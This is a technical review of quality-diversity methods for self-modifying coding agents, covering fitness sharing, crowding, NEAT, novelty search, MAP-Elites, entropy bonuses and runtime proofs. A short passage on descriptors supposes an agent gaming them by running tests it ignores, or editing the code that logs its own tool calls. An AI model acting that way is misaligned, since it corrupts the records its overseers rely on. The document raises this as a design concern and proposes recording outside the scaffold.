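# Quality-diversity methods for keeping self-improving agents from converging on one strategy

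## Self-modifying agents and how they narrow to one strategy

An AI agent is a program that works through a task by repeatedly taking an action and receiving the result. Most current agents consist of a language model and a scaffold (sometimes called a "harness"), which is the code, prompts, memory and tools around the model. The scaffold determines what text the model receives, which tools it can call and what happens after a failed attempt. A self-modifying agent changes its own scaffold or model, and the changed version makes the next change.

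The idea of self-modifying agents is much older than language models. I. J. Good wrote in 1966 about machines that design more capable successors, and in 1987 Jürgen Schmidhuber described a learning system that generates and evaluates modified versions of itself. Early systems had to search through something like assembly code or raw network weights, where hardly any change is useful (Ren, Chen et al., *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, 2026). Language models made the search far smaller because they can propose changes in ordinary code and plain English.

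The evidence on narrowing involves two kinds of self-modification. Some agents rewrite their scaffold while the model inside stays fixed. For example, a coding agent might give itself a tool that edits a few lines of a file instead of replacing the whole file. Other systems update the model's weights. The model answers many problems, a checker or judge scores the answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Ren and colleagues describe scaffold changes as faster and easier to reverse, and weight changes as slower but more stable.

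A system that rewrites scaffolds can store dozens of distinct agents, so its variety lies in the differences between them. Weight training often has only one current model, so variety there depends on how widely that model spreads its probability over different ways of answering.

By late 2026 such systems worked, but there was little evidence that they get better at improving themselves. Wu, Wen and colleagues (2026), in the survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, conclude that systems can retain useful changes and, in limited settings, improve how they produce later ones, but that nobody has established unrestricted or reliably accelerating self-improvement. Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *What Improves, Who Drives It*, warn that a more capable agent is not necessarily better at improving agents. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, reviewed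 114 studies, 90 of which described their own systems as recursive self-improvement. Only 22% of those 90 checked the results of two or more reruns of the whole loop, and a single run cannot show how often a loop narrows to one strategy. Twenty-six studies claimed a better improvement procedure, but only four of them compared an earlier and a later procedure from the same starting point on the same budget. Sakana AI, a Tokyo company that co-developed several of these systems, still places agents that rewrite their own underlying models in a later phase of its plans.

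### One turn of the loop

Most scaffold-rewriting systems repeat the same four steps. Yan, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *The View from Nowhere*, set out a typical version for coding agents:

1. Choose a parent from the archive, the stored set of earlier agents from which new ones can be bred.
2. Let it edit itself. A model reads the record of a task, proposes one change to the prompts, tools or workflow, and the system applies that change to a copy of the parent.
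3. Test the child, first on 10 tasks and then, if it does well enough, on 50 more.
4. Keep or discard it. Children that meet the criteria enter the archive and can become parents themselves.

Training a model's weights on its own answers follows the same loop. The current model is the parent, a round of training is the edit, and the new weights usually replace the old ones.

An agent's score here is the share of test tasks it solves. The population is the set of candidates that can be chosen as the next parent. Selection pressure is how strongly the rules for choosing parents favour high scores. With no pressure, every candidate has the same chance of becoming a parent, and with maximum pressure, only the highest-scoring candidate can. These rules make up the search procedure, which is separate from the agent. Yan and colleagues fixed the rules in advance, but some newer systems let the agent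 revise them too.

### How selection removes variety

Selection makes a population more uniform, and the speed follows from simple arithmetic. Suppose each strategy (a distinct way of solving tasks) leaves offspring in proportion to its score, the scores stay the same and no new strategies appear. Goldberg and Deb, in *A Comparative Analysis of Selection Schemes Used in Genetic Algorithms*, a paper from the early 1990s, solved this case exactly. With two strategies the solution is

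odds after t generations = starting odds × rᵗ

where r is the ratio of the two scores. A strategy that scores 10% better than its rival therefore multiplies its odds by 1.1 each generation. To go from 1% of the population to 99%, its odds must rise from 1:99 to 99:1, a factor of 9,801. That takes ln 9,801 / ln 1.1, or about 96 generations. A strategy that is 50% better needs about 23.

The strategy with the 10% advantage grows slowly at first. It still holds less than a tenth of the population after 24 generations, but reaches half after about 48. A rival strategy can therefore look safe for a long time and then disappear fairly quickly.

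Other selection rules narrow a population much faster. A binary tournament, for example, draws two candidates at random and breeds from the better one. A worse strategy leaves offspring only when both draws come from it, so its share is squared each generation. The better strategy goes from 1% to 99% of the population in about nine generations, regardless of the size of its advantage. Goldberg and Deb suggest that very high growth rates of this sort explain why one popular scheme of the time converged too early and needed large or multiple populations to compensate.

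Diversity can shrink even when all strategies score the same. If each generation is a random sample of the one before, some strategies disappear by chance. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) gives the average loss as 1/N of the remaining diversity each time a population of N candidates is fully replaced. At that rate, a population of 20 would keep about 36% of its diversity after 20 replacements.

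Yan and colleagues ran ten generations of two children each. In ten generations of proportional selection, a strategy with a 10% advantage would only grow from 1% to about 2.5% of a large population. The main danger in runs this short is therefore probably stronger selection pressure rather than gradual takeover. The extreme case is a procedure that always edits the current best agent, because it abandons every other line of descent at the first step.

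### Local optima, deception and stepping stones

Losing the weaker strategies can do harm because the leader's descendants often cannot reach the best solution. Biologists since Sewall Wright in 1932 have pictured this problem as a landscape where each point is a possible design, similar designs lie close together, and height is the score. A local optimum is a hilltop that is not the highest one. Every small step from it leads down, so a procedure that accepts only improvements stops there.

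A landscape is deceptive when following the rising score leads away from the best solutions. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, give the example of a finger trap, a woven tube that tightens when you try to pull your fingers out. To escape, you must first push them further in, which seems to make things worse. They call a problem deceptive if a reasonable evolutionary algorithm will not reach the goal in a reasonable time, so deception depends partly on the algorithm and on how long one is willing to wait. An older definition, from Goldberg in 1987, is narrower and concerns small pieces of a solution that score well but do not combine into the best whole.

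The pushing move is a stepping stone, a candidate with a modest score whose descendants end up better than those of the current leader. Suppose a coding agent solves 40% of its tasks by writing each patch in one go. A variant that writes its own tests first solves only 35%, because its slow tests use up the time limit. Later edits could speed up the tests and raise this lineage to 60%, while the original lineage stalls at 45%. A procedure that keeps only the top scorer would delete the test-writing variant before those edits could be made. Nobody can reliably identify stepping stones in advance, because what distinguishes them is how their descendants perform.

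Recent systems show signs of both problems. *MadEvolve* (2026), which used language models to evolve programs for cosmology, divided its population into "islands", but in several early runs all of the islands ended up with nearly identical programs, and further evolution brought smaller and smaller gains. *Organon* (2026) describes a self-modifying agent that was stuck for 20 attempts on a programming contest problem. After spreading selection away from a leading candidate that had stopped yielding improvements, it made progress again by combining earlier candidates. Neither result comes from a controlled comparison, and the second agent might have made progress anyway, but both fit a search stuck at a local optimum.

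### When the agent also proposes the changes

In classical evolutionary computation, new variants come from a random operator that works the same way no matter how uniform the population becomes. A self-modifying agent generates its own variants. One hypothesis is that once selection has narrowed the population, the surviving agents may also propose a narrower range of changes, which would narrow the population further.

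The hypothesis is more plausible for agents that train their own weights than for agents that rewrite their scaffolds. Training concentrates the weights on a few options, which researchers call entropy collapse, and the same weights then generate the next round of answers. Rewriting a scaffold leaves the model's knowledge intact, but it could narrow the material the model works from, such as the code it reads, its tools and the notes in its memory.

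The closest evidence comes from testing the editing model without selection. In *Mutation Without Variation*, Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026) had language models edit a small program 300 times in a row and accepted every valid edit. They counted the distinct structural forms in each chain of edits, ignoring swaps such as "left" for "right". They ran 150 chains using 50 wordings of the instruction, and 87% of the chains contained fewer than 20 forms. A classical operator that replaces random parts of the program produced about 143.

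That striking gap depends heavily on the set-up. The same model produced about 140 forms on average when told to include "exploratory modifications", but fewer than two when asked for "a small mutation". One reasoning model reached 225. Gurkan and colleagues also used a tiny artificial language and did not check what the programs did when run. Most importantly for the hypothesis, their models never changed and had no population around them. The experiment therefore shows that a language model can produce repetitive variations, but not that a narrowed population makes the model more repetitive.

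Logs from a real self-modifying system are similarly ambiguous. Rong He (2026), in *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?*, analysed the public records of the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that rewrites its own scaffold. Early in one run, three different failures led to the same proposal, to let the agent edit a range of lines instead of rewriting whole files. A separate, fixed model generated these proposals, and the population had had little time to narrow. The repetition therefore more likely reflects a tendency of that model, or the merit of the idea, than narrowing.

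One finding suggests the opposite. When agents on the main benchmark edited themselves, 49% of attempts produced a working child, against 33% when the original agent did all the editing. The rate rose during the self-editing run and fell during the other. Self-editing thus seems to have kept up the supply of candidates, although Rong He's count of working children does not measure how much they differed from one another. Neither study ran a proper test of the hypothesis, which would hold the model fixed and compare the range of changes proposed by a narrow and a varied population with similar scores.

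### What "diversity" can mean

Claims about narrowing are hard to compare because "diversity" refers to at least four things.

Diversity of code is the easiest kind to measure. *SpecEvo* (2026), for example, turns each program into a point in space and computes an index from how evenly the points are spread. But two programs can differ in every line and do the same thing. Lehman and Stanley make use of this fact, since a search over behaviours is manageable partly because so many designs produce the same behaviour. Behaviour can therefore converge while code does not, which is the reverse of what Gurkan and colleagues measured. They cite a case of this in Digital Red Queen, a project in which language models wrote programs that fought each other.

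Diversity of outputs is variation in the wording, notation or layout of answers, while diversity of behaviour is variation in what agents measurably do, such as which tasks they solve. In one run that Yan and colleagues examined, the population together solved 9 more of 60 tasks than its best agent did. Some of that gap is probably luck, since a single agent with unreliable results would also solve more tasks over many attempts than in one. The rest may be abilities that would be lost if only the best agent survived.

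Diversity of strategy matters most for escaping a local optimum, and it is the hardest kind to measure. In *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) count two correct solutions to a mathematics problem as different approaches if they differ meaningfully in mathematical tools, problem setup or viewpoint. Pairs of human annotators agreed on 80% of cases. The researchers then tested a training method that rewards textual variety. The method preserved textual variety, but the number of distinct approaches among 16 correct solutions fell from 2.3 to 1.5 in the smaller of two models. About four fifths of the gain in textual variety came from solutions that used the same approach. A measure of variety in code or wording can therefore stay level, or even rise, while the number of strategies falls.

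### Premature and justified convergence

Even a real loss of strategies is not always a fault. Convergence is justified if one method is better than its rivals and nothing bred from them would overtake it, because the search should then settle on that method and stop spending money on the others. Convergence is premature when the population loses its variety before the search has found the best solutions it could reach. The convergence on a line-editing tool in the Darwin Gödel Machine's logs may well be justified, since we would expect several failures to point to the same missing tool if it really was missing.

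A falling diversity measure doesn't show whether a run has converged too early or has only dropped strategies that weren't worth keeping. Telling the two apart requires knowing what the discarded strategies would have become. The practical substitute is a second run that protects variety on the same budget. If the second run produces better agents, the first converged too early. If its agents are no better, protecting variety didn't help, at least for that task and run length. A single pair of runs will rarely settle the question, because the result of each depends a good deal on chance.

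Noise in the scores makes the judgement even harder. Rong He estimates that retesting alone could shift an agent's measured change in score by about 3.3 percentage points (one standard deviation), while the average self-edit in the main run raised the score by 1.1 points. The system tested each agent only once. With scores this noisy, a procedure that always selects the highest-scoring agent will sometimes discard a better strategy for one that scored higher by chance.

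## How niching, novelty search, MAP-Elites and entropy bonuses work

Researchers have developed several ways to stop selection from removing every strategy but one. Niching makes candidates compete mainly with others like themselves, novelty search rewards unusual behaviour instead of a high score, and MAP-Elites keeps the best candidate of each kind. These three methods come from evolutionary computation and keep several different agents in the population. The entropy bonus comes from reinforcement learning and rewards a single model for spreading probability more evenly across its possible actions.

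To compare these methods, suppose a population holds ten coding agents. Nine use strategy A, writing a patch in one go, and solve 50% of their tasks. One uses strategy B, writing a test that reproduces the bug before patching it, and solves 40%. If the procedure picks parents in proportion to their scores, B's expected share of the next generation is 40/490, or about 8%, slightly less than the 10% it holds now. But with only ten draws, there is a 43% chance that B is never picked and disappears after a single generation.

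### Fitness sharing

Fitness sharing lowers a candidate's score according to how many similar candidates there are. John Holland introduced the idea, and Goldberg and Richardson gave it its usual form in 1987. Sareni and Krähenbühl (1998), in *Fitness Sharing and Niching Methods Revisited*, explain it by analogy with ecology. A niche has limited food, which the animals living there must share. In a search, a niche is a region of design or behaviour where candidates compete only with similar ones.

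The method first measures how similar two candidates are with a sharing function:

sh(d) = 1 − (d/σ)^α if d is less than σ, and 0 otherwise

Here d is the distance between two candidates, σ is the niche radius beyond which they no longer count as similar, and α sets the shape of the curve (usually 1, which gives a straight line). A candidate's niche count is the sum of sh(d) over the whole population, including the candidate itself. Its shared score is its ordinary score divided by its niche count.

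If the nine A agents are identical and B is further than σ from them, each A has a shared score of 50/9, or about 5.6, while B keeps its full 40. The nine As total 50, so the next generation should contain A and B in a ratio of about 5 to 4. The population then stays near that ratio, because every agent has the same shared score there. Sharing reduces the chance of losing B in one generation from 43% to about 0.3%.

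This outcome depends heavily on σ. If the distance between A and B is only half of σ, the balance shifts to two As for every B. If the distance is less than a fifth of σ, B dies out, because it has the lower score and also receives most of the penalty for A's crowd. To set σ well, the designer needs to know how far apart the good strategies are, which is usually something the search is supposed to find out. Sareni and Krähenbühl call this the major flaw of the method. Using a single σ also assumes that all the good strategies are about equally far apart.

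How the procedure selects parents also matters, particularly when it can run only a few tests. In experiments with 30 candidates and 30 generations, tournament selection failed to keep stable groups. The best results came from a sampling method that keeps each candidate's number of offspring close to its expected value. Sharing also requires comparing every pair of candidates, but the time this takes is negligible when each agent takes minutes or hours to test.

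Sharing works less well when there are many mediocre niches. Sareni and Krähenbühl tested it on a deceptive problem with 32 best solutions and several million inferior local optima. With 100 candidates and 200 generations, plain sharing found none of the 32. Raising the scores to a high power before dividing them makes the best solutions stand out. Goldberg had solved the same problem this way, with a power of 15 and a population of 5,000. But a power of 15 turns the 5-to-4 balance between A and B into roughly 28 to 1, which is too lopsided for a population of ten to keep any candidates at B.

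Clearing, a relative of sharing that Pétrowski proposed in 1996, did much better and kept 14 or 15 of the 32 solutions. It gives the best few members of each niche their full score and the rest zero. With one place per niche, one A keeps its 50, the other eight As get zero and B keeps its 40. Clearing still needs a niche radius.

### Crowding

Crowding changes which candidate a new one replaces, without changing any scores. In Kenneth De Jong's original 1975 version, each new candidate replaces the most similar member of a small random sample. If the sample contains nothing similar, the new candidate replaces a dissimilar one, which researchers call a replacement error. These errors were common enough to make the original version fairly ineffective at keeping several solutions.

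In Samir Mahfoud's deterministic crowding, from 1995, each child competes with the parent it most resembles and replaces it only if the child scores higher. Agents that rewrite their scaffolds usually have just one parent, so each child would compete with that parent.

In the example, the As can't displace B because they never compete with it, and no one has to choose a niche radius. But the split stays at nine to one until a child changes strategy. Sareni and Krähenbühl likewise found that the final distribution under crowding depends strongly on the initial one.

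B can also disappear when its own child replaces it. Suppose B edits out its testing step, and the resulting child solves 50% of the tasks. The child replaces B, and the population loses B's strategy. Sareni and Krähenbühl saw a similar loss when they ran deterministic crowding on a test function with five peaks. The search found all five within the first generations, but candidates on the third peak gradually moved to the fourth, and by generation 200 the third was empty.

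### Species and islands

*Evolving Neural Networks through Augmenting Topologies* (Stanley and Miikkulainen, 2002) describes NEAT, a method that evolves small neural networks by adding neurons and connections. A new connection usually lowers a network's score until evolution has tuned its weight, so ordinary selection tends to remove it too soon. To give new structure time to become useful, NEAT groups similar networks into species and makes them compete mainly within their own species.

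To measure similarity, NEAT gives every new connection a serial number that its descendants inherit. If two networks both contain connection 7, they got it from the same origin. The distance between two networks is

δ = c₁E/N + c₂D/N + c₃W

where E and D count the connections that only one of the two networks has. E covers those with serial numbers beyond the other network's range, and D covers those within it. N is the number of genes in the larger network, W is the average difference in the weights of the connections they share, and c₁, c₂ and c₃ set the importance of each part.

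NEAT compares each network with one member of every existing species and places it in the first species within a threshold distance. If none is close enough, the network starts a new species. NEAT then divides each network's score by the size of its species, which is fitness sharing with a sharp boundary. B would form its own species and receive four ninths of the offspring. In the experiments, however, a species could no longer reproduce once its best score had gone 15 generations without improving.

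Coding agents could track ancestry in a similar way, since version control already records which edits two agents have in common. But shared ancestry is an imperfect guide to strategy. Stanley and Miikkulainen note that networks that compute the same function can look very different.

Island models don't require a measure of similarity. They split the population into groups that evolve separately and occasionally copy a few candidates between them. The idea has roots in biology, where Sewall Wright argued that a species split into partly isolated groups can explore more of the fitness landscape. The designer chooses the number and size of the islands, which islands exchange candidates, how often, and which candidates migrate. Frequent migration between many neighbours makes the islands behave more like one large population.

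Isolation protects a strategy only if its stronger rivals are on other islands. If the ten agents are split into two islands of five, B shares its island with four As and has a 40% chance of disappearing in one generation, only slightly below the 43% in the undivided population. B would be much more likely to survive if it arose on an island that A had not yet reached. Separate islands can still arrive at the same strategy, as happened in early runs of *MadEvolve*.

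### Novelty search

Niching still uses the score to guide the search. In *Exploiting Open-Endedness to Solve Problems Through the Search for Novelty*, Lehman and Stanley (2008) proposed ignoring the score. They argued that on deceptive problems, pursuing the objective may prevent the search from reaching it.

Novelty search needs a behaviour descriptor, the measured features that summarise what a candidate did. For a robot in a maze, this could be the position where it stopped. The novelty of a candidate x is its average distance from the k most similar behaviours:

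ρ(x) = (1/k) × [dist(x, μ₁) + … + dist(x, μₖ)]

The neighbours μ₁ to μₖ come from the current population and from an archive of past behaviours. An ordinary evolutionary algorithm runs with novelty in place of the score. Candidates whose novelty exceeds a threshold enter the archive permanently. The procedure checks the real objective only to see whether it has found a solution and can stop.

In this method, the archive serves mainly as a memory. Without it, the population could leave one region, explore another, and then return to the first because no individuals remained there. Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, call this cycling and note that an archive limits it but does not eliminate it.

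If the distance between A and B is 1, the distance between identical agents is 0, and k is 3, each A has three identical neighbours and therefore a novelty of 0. B's three nearest neighbours are all As, so its novelty is 1. This makes B the only agent worth breeding from, despite its lower score. Once there are four Bs, each of them also has three identical neighbours and a novelty of 0. From then on, only a third strategy can have a novelty above 0.

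Novelty search can lead to good solutions because easy behaviours run out. A two-legged robot can fall over in only so many ways. Once the search has found them, the robot must stay upright for a while to do anything new, and eventually it must walk. This reasoning works best when the task limits what a candidate can do. In a maze with gaps in its outer walls, novelty search rarely reached the goal, because robots could always do something new by wandering in another direction.

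Coding agents can easily find new behaviours that are useless. An agent that crashes immediately, or one that deletes every file it opens, would be just as novel as B in the example. Pure novelty search therefore looks like a poor choice for coding agents when each test is expensive.

In 2011 Lehman and Stanley added the score back to novelty search, using local competition. As Mouret and Clune retell their argument, it makes little sense for bacteria and butterflies to compete with bears on speed. Each candidate instead has two objectives, to be novel and to score well relative to its 15 nearest neighbours in behaviour. This makes the method a quality-diversity (QD) algorithm, which looks for a set of good solutions that behave differently from one another.

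The competition is only partly local. Candidates earn credit for beating their neighbours, but then compete with the whole population on that credit. A small improvement in one region can therefore lose to a large one elsewhere, and Mouret and Clune consider the resulting pressures hard to predict. Early in a run, a candidate's nearest neighbours may also be very different from it. In a population of ten, B's neighbours would be the nine As, which all outscore it, so only the novelty objective would keep B in the population.

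### MAP-Elites

Mouret and Clune developed a simpler algorithm called MAP-Elites, short for Multi-dimensional Archive of Phenotypic Elites. The designer picks a few features of behaviour or design and divides each into ranges. The combinations of ranges form a grid, and each cell stores an elite, the best-scoring candidate found so far with those features. For chess programs, they suggest features such as aggressiveness and speed of play, with the share of games won as the score.

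The default version works as follows:

1. Generate some random candidates, test them and place each in the cell that matches its features. If several belong in the same cell, keep the best.
2. Pick a filled cell at random, with equal probability for all of them, and make a changed copy of its elite.
3. Test this child and measure both its score and its features.
4. Store the child if its cell is empty or if it outscores the occupant. Otherwise discard it.
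5. Repeat from step 2 until the budget runs out.

Suppose the only feature is whether an agent writes a test before patching. One A goes into the "no" cell, and the other eight are discarded because they don't outscore it. B goes into the "yes" cell. From then on, each strategy supplies the parent half of the time, even though A started with nine tenths of the population. If the feature were instead code length, and both scaffolds had about 900 lines, A and B would belong in the same cell and only A would survive.

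A child can land in a different cell from its parent. If an edit to A adds a testing step, the child belongs in B's cell and replaces B if it solves more than 40% of the tasks. Progress on one strategy can therefore help another. When Mouret and Clune traced the ancestors of four elites in a preliminary experiment with small neural networks, the lineages had often passed through many regions of the grid, as we would expect if candidates in one niche serve as stepping stones to another.

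Researchers usually judge such an archive by two measures. Coverage is the share of fillable cells that the search fills. The QD score is the sum of the best scores in each filled cell, so the archive with one A and one B has a QD score of 90, and the archive with only A has 50. *Soft Quality-Diversity Optimization* (Hedayatian and Nikolaidis, 2025) credits the QD score to Pugh and colleagues, who proposed it in 2016.

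A QD score is hard to interpret on its own. Three agents that each solve 30% of the tasks also reach 90, although none performs nearly as well as A. A finer grid can raise the total without any agent improving, because more agents occupy their own cells. The score is therefore useful for comparing search procedures on the same features and grid, preferably alongside the score of the best single agent.

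*Discrete Gene Crossover Accelerates Solution Discovery in Quality-Diversity Algorithms* (Hutchinson, Herrmann and Smith, 2026) describes several limits of MAP-Elites. Choosing parents at random directs no extra effort towards empty or weak regions. A fixed grid may waste tests on unimportant distinctions and miss important ones. The replacement rule can also discard stepping stones, because a weak candidate is protected from rivals in other niches but must immediately beat the current occupant of its own cell. For example, if a second test-writing agent has a promising design but solves only 35% of the tasks, B keeps the cell and the promising design is lost.

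Vassiliades and Mouret (2018) point out in *Discovering the Elite Hypervolume by Leveraging Interspecies Correlation* that the algorithm also needs many tests. Self-modifying agents get very few. The runs that Yan and colleagues examined produced only 20 children each. On a grid of 100 cells, about four fifths would still be empty at the end of such a run. The archive keeps all children that land in different cells, whatever they score, so the score would have little influence on which children it keeps. With so few tests, a grid of perhaps four to eight cells seems more sensible.

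### Variants without a fixed grid

A grid with many features has too many cells to manage. If each feature is divided into ten ranges, two features make 100 cells and six make a million. One remedy is to fix the number of cells in advance, scatter their centres across the space of behaviours and assign each candidate to the nearest centre. But Hedayatian and Nikolaidis note that with many features the cells become very large, so a small change to an agent rarely moves it into a new cell.

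*Dominated Novelty Search* (Bahlous-Boldi, Faldor and colleagues, 2025) uses no cells. It gives each candidate a competition score, which is its average distance in behaviour from the k nearest candidates that perform at least as well. If no other candidate performs as well, the score is infinite. The method ranks old and new candidates together by this score and keeps the top ones, up to the archive's capacity. A candidate can therefore survive if it outperforms those that behave similarly, even when candidates with very different behaviour perform better.

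With k set to 3, each A has three equally good neighbours at distance 0, so its competition score is 0, while B's is 1. An archive with room for two therefore keeps B and one of the As. If one A solved 51% of the tasks instead of 50%, its competition score would be infinite and it would rank ahead of B. The method needs neither a grid nor a niche radius, and Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues report that it outperforms existing QD methods on standard benchmarks. But it can still keep a useless agent if that agent behaves differently from every better one.

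This method normally picks parents from the archive at random. In *From Admission to Retention*, Calamita, Mendicini and colleagues (2026) tested whether favouring high scorers helps. On a simulated walking robot, making the top-ranked parent seven times as likely to be picked as the lowest-ranked one gave about the same results as random choice. Making it 22,000 times as likely cut the QD score by 44% with an archive of 1,024 and by 64% with an archive of 4,096. The best score hardly changed, so the loss was in diversity. These runs lasted thousands of generations, far longer than any run of self-modifying agents, but they suggest that a rule for keeping varied candidates can fail if the procedure picks parents almost exclusively from the top scorers.

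Hedayatian and Nikolaidis take a different approach, which they call Soft QD. They treat each candidate as a lamp that lights up the behaviours around it, with a brightness proportional to its score. The value at any behaviour b is the strongest light that reaches it:

v(b) = the largest value, over all candidates, of score × exp(−distance²/2σ²)

The Soft QD score is the total of v(b) over the space of behaviours. Eight extra copies of A add nothing, because they don't raise v(b) anywhere above the level set by the first copy. If B is far enough from A, it adds an amount proportional to its own score. As σ shrinks towards zero, the Soft QD score approaches the ordinary QD score on a very fine grid, apart from a constant factor.

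Their algorithm, SQUAD, maximises an approximation of this total. It adds up all the scores and subtracts a penalty for each pair of candidates:

penalty = √(score₁ × score₂) × exp(−distance²/γ²)

For one A and one B, the result is about 45 if they behave identically and close to 90 if they behave very differently. SQUAD improves candidates by following the gradient, so their scores and descriptors must change smoothly with their parameters. Edits to scaffold code don't allow this, but the Soft QD score could still be used to compare two archives of coding agents. The designer also has to choose σ or γ, which involves much of the same difficulty as choosing a niche radius.

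### The entropy bonus

Weight training often has no population in which to protect B, so variety has to come from the model's policy, the rule that assigns a probability to each possible action in each situation. For a language model, an action is usually the next token (a word or part of a word). If the rewards stay fixed and training maximizes only reward, the best policy puts all its probability on the option with the highest reward.

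Ronald Williams and Jing Peng proposed a remedy in 1991, which was to reward the policy for its entropy as well. For a single choice among several options, training then maximises

Σ pᵢrᵢ + β × H(p), where H(p) = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the probability of option i and rᵢ is its reward. The entropy H(p) is zero if one option is certain and highest if all options are equally likely. The coefficient β sets how much reward the policy gives up for variety.

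The best probabilities follow from a short calculation. They have to add up to 1, so we attach a Lagrange multiplier λ to that condition and set the derivative for each option to zero:

rᵢ − β(ln pᵢ + 1) − λ = 0

Solving for ln pᵢ gives rᵢ/β plus a constant that is the same for every option. Therefore

pᵢ ∝ exp(rᵢ/β), and for two options pA/pB = exp((rA − rB)/β)

If A scores 0.5 and B scores 0.4, the ratio of their probabilities at β = 0.1 is e¹, or about 2.7, so the policy uses A 73% of the time and B 27%. At β = 0.01 the ratio is e¹⁰, and B appears about once in 22,000 attempts. (Calamita and colleagues used the same exponential rule to pick parents by rank, which is why the same number came up there.) If the model makes 16 attempts at each problem, it will use B about four times at the higher β and practically never at the lower one. Training cannot improve a strategy that never appears,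 because that strategy earns no rewards.

The right value of β depends on the scale of the rewards. Recording the same scores as 50 and 40 while leaving β at 0.1 raises the ratio of A's probability to B's to e¹⁰⁰, so the policy almost never chooses B. The right value also depends on the number of options, because the bonus rewards useless variety too. If the policy can also choose among 1,000 options that all score zero, the optimum at β = 0.1 gives A 12%, B less than 5% and the useless options 83%. Language models choose among tens of thousands of tokens at every step, so a β large enough to protect B could also fill the answers with nonsense.

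Spreading probability over tokens doesn't necessarily spread it over strategies either. Two wordings of strategy A can raise the entropy as much as one wording of strategy A and one of strategy B. Lee and colleagues tested a reward for textual variety that had a similar weakness.

An entropy bonus also protects B less securely than an archive does. Both strategies depend on the same weights, so an update that improves A may damage B, and there is no separate copy of B to return to. An archive keeps B's code unchanged until B is replaced. But a single policy can learn to use A on some tasks and B on others, and what it learns from one strategy may help with the other. The two approaches can be combined, for example in an archive of scaffolds around a model trained with an entropy bonus.

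### Choosing a distance or descriptor for a coding agent

All the population methods except islands require someone to decide which agents count as similar. In the example, MAP-Elites kept B with one descriptor and deleted it with another. Robots have fairly natural descriptors, such as where they end up or how often each foot touches the ground. Coding agents have no obvious equivalent, and each likely candidate has drawbacks.

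Code length is easy to measure but has little to do with strategy. A procedure that protects variety in code length could fill its whole archive with copies of one strategy, padded with different amounts of unused code.

Edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one program into another, is somewhat more informative but can be badly misleading. Renaming a variable throughout the scaffold changes hundreds of lines without changing the strategy, whereas adding one line to the prompt, "write a failing test first", turns A into B. In their work on MAP-Elites, Vassiliades and Mouret argue that elites with very different behaviours are likely to be close together in design space, because good solutions have much in common. The distance between designs could then be too small to distinguish B from A.

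Embeddings are lists of numbers that a model computes from a text so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. They should react less to renamed variables than edit distance does. But an embedding typically has hundreds of dimensions, too many for a grid unless the designer first compresses them to a few. Dominated novelty search could use embeddings directly because it only needs distances. Interpreting those distances is the harder problem. Two agents might be far apart because they work differently or because one has longer comments.

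Records of tool use reflect an agent's behavior more closely. The descriptor could be the share of an agent's actions that run tests, search the code or edit files, or whether the agent runs a test before its first edit. The last of these separates A from B exactly, and recording it takes almost no extra work because the agents attempt the tasks anyway. It would miss any difference in how agents reason between tool calls.

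The set of tasks an agent solves is the descriptor most directly tied to usefulness, since it favours agents that can do what others can't, but it is noisy. Suppose agent A solves 30 of 60 tasks and agent B solves 24. Their results might differ on as few as six tasks. If A has a 50% chance of solving each of 20 of the tasks, two runs of A would differ on ten tasks on average, so they could easily look more different than A and B. The descriptor also can't distinguish two strategies that solve the same tasks by different routes, even if only one of them has room to improve.

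For a short run with a small archive, a few coarse categories of tool use are probably the most practical starting point. An agent could still game them, for example by running a test and ignoring the result, which would count as a new strategy. An agent that edits its own scaffold could also change the code that records its tool calls, so the records should come from outside the scaffold. Before a long run, a designer can check any descriptor with two small tests. The first runs the same agent several times to see whether it stays in the same niche. The second runs a few agents that people have judged to use different strategies to see whether they land in different niches.

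## What has been proved about diversity and escape from local optima

Researchers can prove how many candidates a simple evolutionary algorithm must test, on average, before it reaches its goal. These proofs, called runtime analyses, deal with strings of bits rather than coding agents. Unlike most experiments, they show exactly which conditions a method needs and why it fails without them.

### Two peaks and a population of ten

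The standard test problem is TwoMax. Each candidate is a string of n bits, and its score is the number of ones or the number of zeros, whichever is larger. With 100 bits, a string with 70 ones scores 70, and so does a string with 30 ones, because it has 70 zeros. Strings with 50 of each score lowest, and the two peaks are the strings of all ones and all zeros. A method passes the test if it finds both peaks in a reasonable time.

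*Theoretical analysis of diversity mechanisms for global exploration* (Friedrich, Oliveto and colleagues, 2008) compares several diversity mechanisms on this problem by adding each to the same basic algorithm. It uses a version in which one peak is slightly higher, while *The Benefits of Population Diversity in Evolutionary Algorithms* (Sudholt, 2018) restates the results for two equal peaks. The basic algorithm starts with μ random strings. At each step it copies a randomly chosen parent, flipping each bit with probability 1/n. The child replaces the worst string in the population if it scores at least as well.

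Without a diversity mechanism, this algorithm almost never finds both peaks. The theorem applies when the population size μ grows more slowly than n/log n, where n is the number of bits, so it covers any fixed population size, including ten. As n grows, the chance of finding both peaks within n^(n−1) steps approaches zero, and the average time to find both is at least of order nⁿ steps. For 100 bits, nⁿ is 10²⁰⁰.

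Suppose one of ten strings reaches all zeros first. About 37% of children are exact copies of their parent, and each new copy of the all-zeros string replaces the worst string left. These copies fill the population in about 77 steps on average. Even a string one bit short of the other peak, all ones, has a 3% chance of reaching it in that time. Once the population is all zeros, a single mutation would have to flip all 100 bits to reach the other peak.

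Even when duplicates are forbidden, a population that is small compared with √n, where n is the string length, fills up with near-copies of one peak. If the peak is a string of 100 zeros, for example, the near-copies include strings with 99 zeros and a single 1. An archive of coding agents that rejects only identical code could fail in the same way.

Deterministic crowding, where each child competes only with its parent, works much better. For any population size μ that grows no faster than a power of n, every string reaches a peak in an average time of order μn log n. The population then contains both peaks with probability at least 1 − 2^(−μ+1). For a population of ten, this bound is 511/512, or 99.8%. The formula follows because the ten lineages never interact and each of the other nine has an even chance of reaching the same peak as the first.

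The benefit proved for crowding therefore comes from making independent attempts. Ten separate hill-climbers sharing the same budget would do just as well, so a designer of self-modifying agents could get similar protection from local optima by starting several short runs instead of one long one.

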